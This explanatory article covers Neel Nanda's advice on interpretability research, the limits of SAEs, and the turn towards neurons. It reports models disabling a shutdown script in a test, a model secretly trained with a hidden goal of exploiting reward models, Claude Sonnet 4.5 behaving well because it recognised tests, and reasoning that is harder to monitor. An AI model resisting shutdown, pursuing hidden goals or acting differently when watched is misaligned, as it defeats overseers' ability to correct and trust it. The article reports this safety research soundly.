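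Publishing incentives conflict with much of this advice. Nanda thinks peer reviewers favour work that seems new and exciting, which rewards ambitious but shaky claims over simple, solid ones. He believes careful replications and negative results add to knowledge, but many reviewers do not seem to count them as novel. He isn't sure whether admitting limitations makes a paper easier or harder to publish. He also tells researchers to build a paper around a clear narrative of one to three claims, but acknowledges that this tempts them to ignore results that don't fit.

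Nanda reports only positive reactions to the negative results he has published, and says good researchers recognize exaggeration. But he is well known in the field and admits he has less need to care about conferences than most of his readers. A newcomer may need a first paper to get a job or a PhD place, and Nanda calls public research their best credential. He usually advises the people he mentors to do the best science they can for most of the project, then present it in whatever way suits a conference. If that makes the paper noticeably worse, they can undo the changes in the version they post online. This advice helps with presentation, but a beginner who wants to please reviewers may already have passed over a useful replication when choosing the project.

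## Why does Nanda warn against building research around one technique?

A project can go wrong from the start if the researcher picks the technique first. Suppose a student who has just learned to use SAEs spends two weeks trying to detect sarcasm with one, and finds a component that classifies 80% of sentences correctly. Nobody needed a sarcasm detector, and a linear probe, or just asking the model, might have got 95% right. Nanda wrote in September 2025 that a project's motivation "should not just be 'what if we used SAEs for X?'" unless there is a good argument for it.

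Nanda wants people to start with a question and try the obvious method first, which often means talking to the model and watching what it does. His team calls this method minimalism. Researchers begin with prompting, reading the model's reasoning, steering and probing, and design something new only when these fail. Nanda, Engels and colleagues admit that interpretability researchers, themselves included, have a strong bias towards fancy techniques. A newcomer who has just spent a month learning such techniques has even more reason to want to use them.

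### When prompting was enough

Nanda's team followed this advice when it investigated whether AI models try to preserve themselves. In the test, a model solves maths problems in a computer terminal and runs a command to get each new one. It learns that the computer will shut down before all the problems are solved, but the model can disable the shutdown script. Some models disabled it even after being told "please let us shut you down", which looked like a survival instinct.

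Methods that use a model's internals take a lot of compute on a model as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the team began by reading Gemini's written reasoning. Gemini seemed confused by two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it sometimes prioritised the maths. The team then added to the prompt that the shutdown took precedence over everything else. Gemini complied every time, and the team ended its investigation there.

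The second step matters more than the first because a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong. If Gemini was confused, a clearer instruction should have changed its behaviour, and it did. Gemini might still resist a shutdown for other reasons, but the result shows that a survival instinct isn't needed to explain what happened in this test.

### Three fads

Nanda calls a line of research a "fad" if it is very popular for a year or so, makes some progress, runs into its limits and then loses most of its followers. He names three fads, and he contributed to all of them.

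Some researchers train small networks on artificial tasks and work out how they solve them. Nanda's best-known early work showed that one such network used trigonometry to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2. He no longer recommends these projects. Researchers already know that networks like this can sometimes be understood, and he doubts that more specific findings will carry over to real language models.

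Another is finding circuits by intervening on a model's components. The classic study traced how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", using activation patching to find the responsible attention heads (the parts that move information between words). Nanda still thinks people should learn patching, but he says that once researchers had found a circuit, there was rarely an obvious next step. Each component tended to do several jobs, so the model's actual workings were more complicated than the circuit showed, and researchers lacked the tools to investigate further. He makes an exception for projects that use a circuit to reveal something deeper and less obvious about the model. He is also more hopeful about attribution graphs, which first replace a model's components with units that are easier to interpret.

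The most recent fad is incremental work on SAEs, which for Nanda includes small improvements to the design, first demonstrations that SAEs can do some task, and papers that pick a task and test how well SAEs do on it. He thinks this work made sense when SAEs might have transformed the field, but no longer does. He still encourages substantially different ways of breaking activations into components, attempts to fix a conceptual flaw in SAEs, and projects that use an SAE as one tool among several. Researchers are still refining SAEs, and in June Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included early results on a variant called turn-averaged SAEs.

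None of this applies to a newcomer's first throwaway projects. Nanda also describes his list as a set of nudges and tells people who believe in one of these directions to pursue it.

### How SAEs compared with simpler methods

Doubts about SAEs began with how much they leave out. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that when researchers replaced a language model's activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction of them, the model usually predicted text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Nanda agreed that this seemed true, but replied that nobody really knew how to evaluate SAEs and guessed that they could be useful anyway.

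His team then tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could help detect harmful intent in users' messages (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025, *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*). They trained classifiers on one set of messages and tested them on quite different ones, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. An ordinary linear probe could use all of the model's activations, while the SAE-based classifiers could use only a few SAE components. The team expected the SAE-based classifiers to do better on unfamiliar messages, because a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on coincidental patterns in the training data.

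Instead, the ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar messages. A single SAE component could not fit the training data, and a classifier with about 20 components fitted it but did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar messages. Training the SAE on chat data closed only about half of that gap. The team cut back its SAE research as a result.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) was a broader comparison. It covered 500 concepts and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, and measured how well each method could detect a concept in text and steer the model towards it. A detection score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and is high only if the output expresses the concept, follows the user's instruction and reads fluently.

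| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Difference in means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| SAE component chosen by its description | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| SAE component chosen with labelled examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |

Difference in means, the method used to compute the happiness vector, beat SAEs on both tasks despite needing only averaging and subtraction. The bottom two rows also show how much the choice of component can matter. Labelled examples brought SAEs close to the best detection scores but did not improve steering.

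Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offered an explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*. A component that becomes active when a model reads about a concept often does little to make the model write about it. When they discarded the components with little effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods trained on labelled data. So the poor result came partly from choosing the wrong components. But tripling the SAE score in the table would only raise it to about 0.5, well short of prompting.

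Nanda still recommends SAEs for open-ended exploration. Two of his MATS scholars, using SAEs to study why models make up facts, came across components that seemed to track whether the model recognised a person or thing. Strengthening one kind made the model invent answers instead of admitting ignorance, and strengthening the other made it refuse simple questions. No one had thought to look for these components, so no one could have trained a probe for them beforehand. When researchers know what they want to find, Nanda, Engels and colleagues recommend building a dataset for it instead.

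### A contest to find a hidden goal

Nanda is enthusiastic about tests that compare how well techniques find something the organisers already know. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues secretly trained a model to exploit the flaws of reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes where chocolate did not belong, because it had learned that reward models gave high scores to such recipes. Four teams then tried to identify the model's objective.

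Nanda says interpretability teams came first and third and a "black box" team came second, and he calls the result a bit ambiguous. All three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The "black box" team relied on the model's behaviour and a search of the training data, so it had far more to work with than an ordinary user. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it did not find the goal. The contest cannot show how much interpretability helped, because there were only four teams and the one without the weights also lacked the training data.

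Later work from Anthropic separated the two better. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one network to describe activations in English and another to reconstruct the activations from the description, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. AI agents with this tool beat the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without access to that model's training data.

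### Starting from a goal

Nanda's team turned these lessons into a general approach in December 2025. A project should have a "North Star" (a goal that would help make advanced AI safe) and a proxy task (something researchers can measure now to see whether they are getting closer to that goal). Nanda, Engels and colleagues regret spending much of 2024 on making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer components. Those measures improved, but nobody could say what a given improvement meant for understanding a model.

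They contrast this with a problem Anthropic had when testing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The North Star here is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, and the proxy task is to suppress that awareness in a current model. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it despite years of work on them.

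A proxy task can also mislead researchers. A lie detector that only detects lies when the model writes "I should lie now" might get an excellent score but miss every model that lies without writing anything like that. The team therefore wants researchers to keep asking how the task could differ from the real goal, and to change the task if it does.

More open-ended projects can begin with curiosity if they have a deadline. Nanda's team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working, and looks for a proxy task at the end to check what it has learned. It often suggests that less experienced researchers choose a tentative task at the start and revise it after a few days. Jack Lindsey, whose team did the work on Sonnet 4.5, finds such tasks useful mainly as a final check. One of his projects explored the vague question "What is the Assistant?" for a month or two before producing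 anything solid. Nanda and his colleagues think this works for Lindsey because he has excellent research taste and early access to new models, both of which most newcomers lack.

### The case for full understanding

Nanda once hoped that researchers would completely reverse-engineer neural networks, but he now considers this "basically doomed". He thinks models have some understandable structure that drives their important actions, plus a very long tail of minor rules of thumb. A researcher can ignore that tail when looking for the cause of one behaviour, but not when trying to guarantee that a model is safe.

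Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that two explanations of a model may predict the same behaviour until it is too late, as with a model that only pretends to be well behaved. Researchers who understood the mechanism could tell the explanations apart, much as a programmer learns more from stepping through a program than from reading its printed messages. Gao also disputes that ambitious work lacks feedback, since researchers can measure whether their circuits are getting simpler while still accounting for the model's behaviour. He and his colleagues had trained networks in which most weights are zero, and the circuits in these were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks of similar ability. Nanda's team acknowledges progress on such networks but sees no sign that they will become efficient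 enough for the most capable models.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum objected to planning backwards from a goal at all, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues more narrowly that if interpretability has to beat black-box methods on a practical task, the work that survives will be whatever beats them, which may not be the work that explains the most.

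The team's approach partly answers this complaint, because a proxy task can test understanding. For example, a researcher who claims that one direction in a model controls whether it refuses requests can remove that direction and check whether the model stops refusing. But such tests still favour explanations that soon lead to predictions. Nanda's team is sceptical of long-term bets without milestones, and someone who thinks the great discoveries will look useless for ten years has little reason to accept the team's rule. A few years of results from a young field will not settle this disagreement about how science progresses.

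### Late 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team, long the best known for pursuing the ambitious programme, has moved towards Nanda's position. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team was focusing more on research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new ways of studying how models think. The team needs to explain real incidents, such as models attacking other people's computer systems or trying to hide forbidden actions. The change supports Nanda's view of where effort is most useful now, but it is little evidence about whether full understanding is possible.

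One of Lindsey's reasons complicates Nanda's advice on black-box methods. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The shutdown investigation was easy because Gemini's confusion was obvious from what it wrote. Reading a model's reasoning is still quick enough to try first, but researchers will be able to conclude less and less from finding nothing there.

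Cammarata's Goodfire essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenges Nanda's pessimism more directly. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because individual neurons, the basic units of a network, seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence, including some he had helped to find. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, about 90% of neurons have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. An OpenAI project he started in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the new figures preliminary and notes that they depend on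 what counts as one job.

In November, his colleagues published more detailed experiments in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a newer Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Bushnaq's old objection to SAEs may apply to this result, because a small rise in prediction error can represent a large loss of ability. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons, which another model used to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy, since random text is usually unrelated to the neuron. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, on LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts Goodfire had used and wanted to see the same tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn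 from the prompt. Safety researchers worry most about unfamiliar situations, so descriptions that hold only for ordinary text would be of limited use to them.

Other groups have reached similar conclusions about neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons could be as small and accurate as those made of SAE components. Earlier comparisons had used a layer's output, which mixes the contributions of many neurons, instead of the neurons' own activations. If this finding holds, SAEs had looked better than neurons partly because of a poor baseline.

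Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) then tested neurons on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They picked neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without any extra training. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search in most cases, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. In a companion piece, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases. A neuron may respond to seemingly unrelated things but contribute the same concept, such as the name "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel.

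These results weaken one of Nanda's reasons for giving up on full reverse engineering. His team had pointed to the errors that SAEs make when they approximate a model, and researchers who study the neurons directly avoid those errors. But the team also listed obstacles that would remain even if neurons were readable. Models can compensate when a researcher disables a part, and their behaviour increasingly depends on long chains of reasoning and outside tools. Even with a correct label for every neuron, researchers would still need to work out how millions of them work together.

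Neurons are now another easy thing for a newcomer to try, especially without labelled examples to train a probe. They could also become the next fad. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership. A student who now asks "what if we used neurons for X?" is repeating the mistake of building research around one technique.

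Simple methods can mislead as well. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours when added at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated one. Someone who had tested the happiness vector only at 8v would have no grounds to assume that 16v would produce more happiness.
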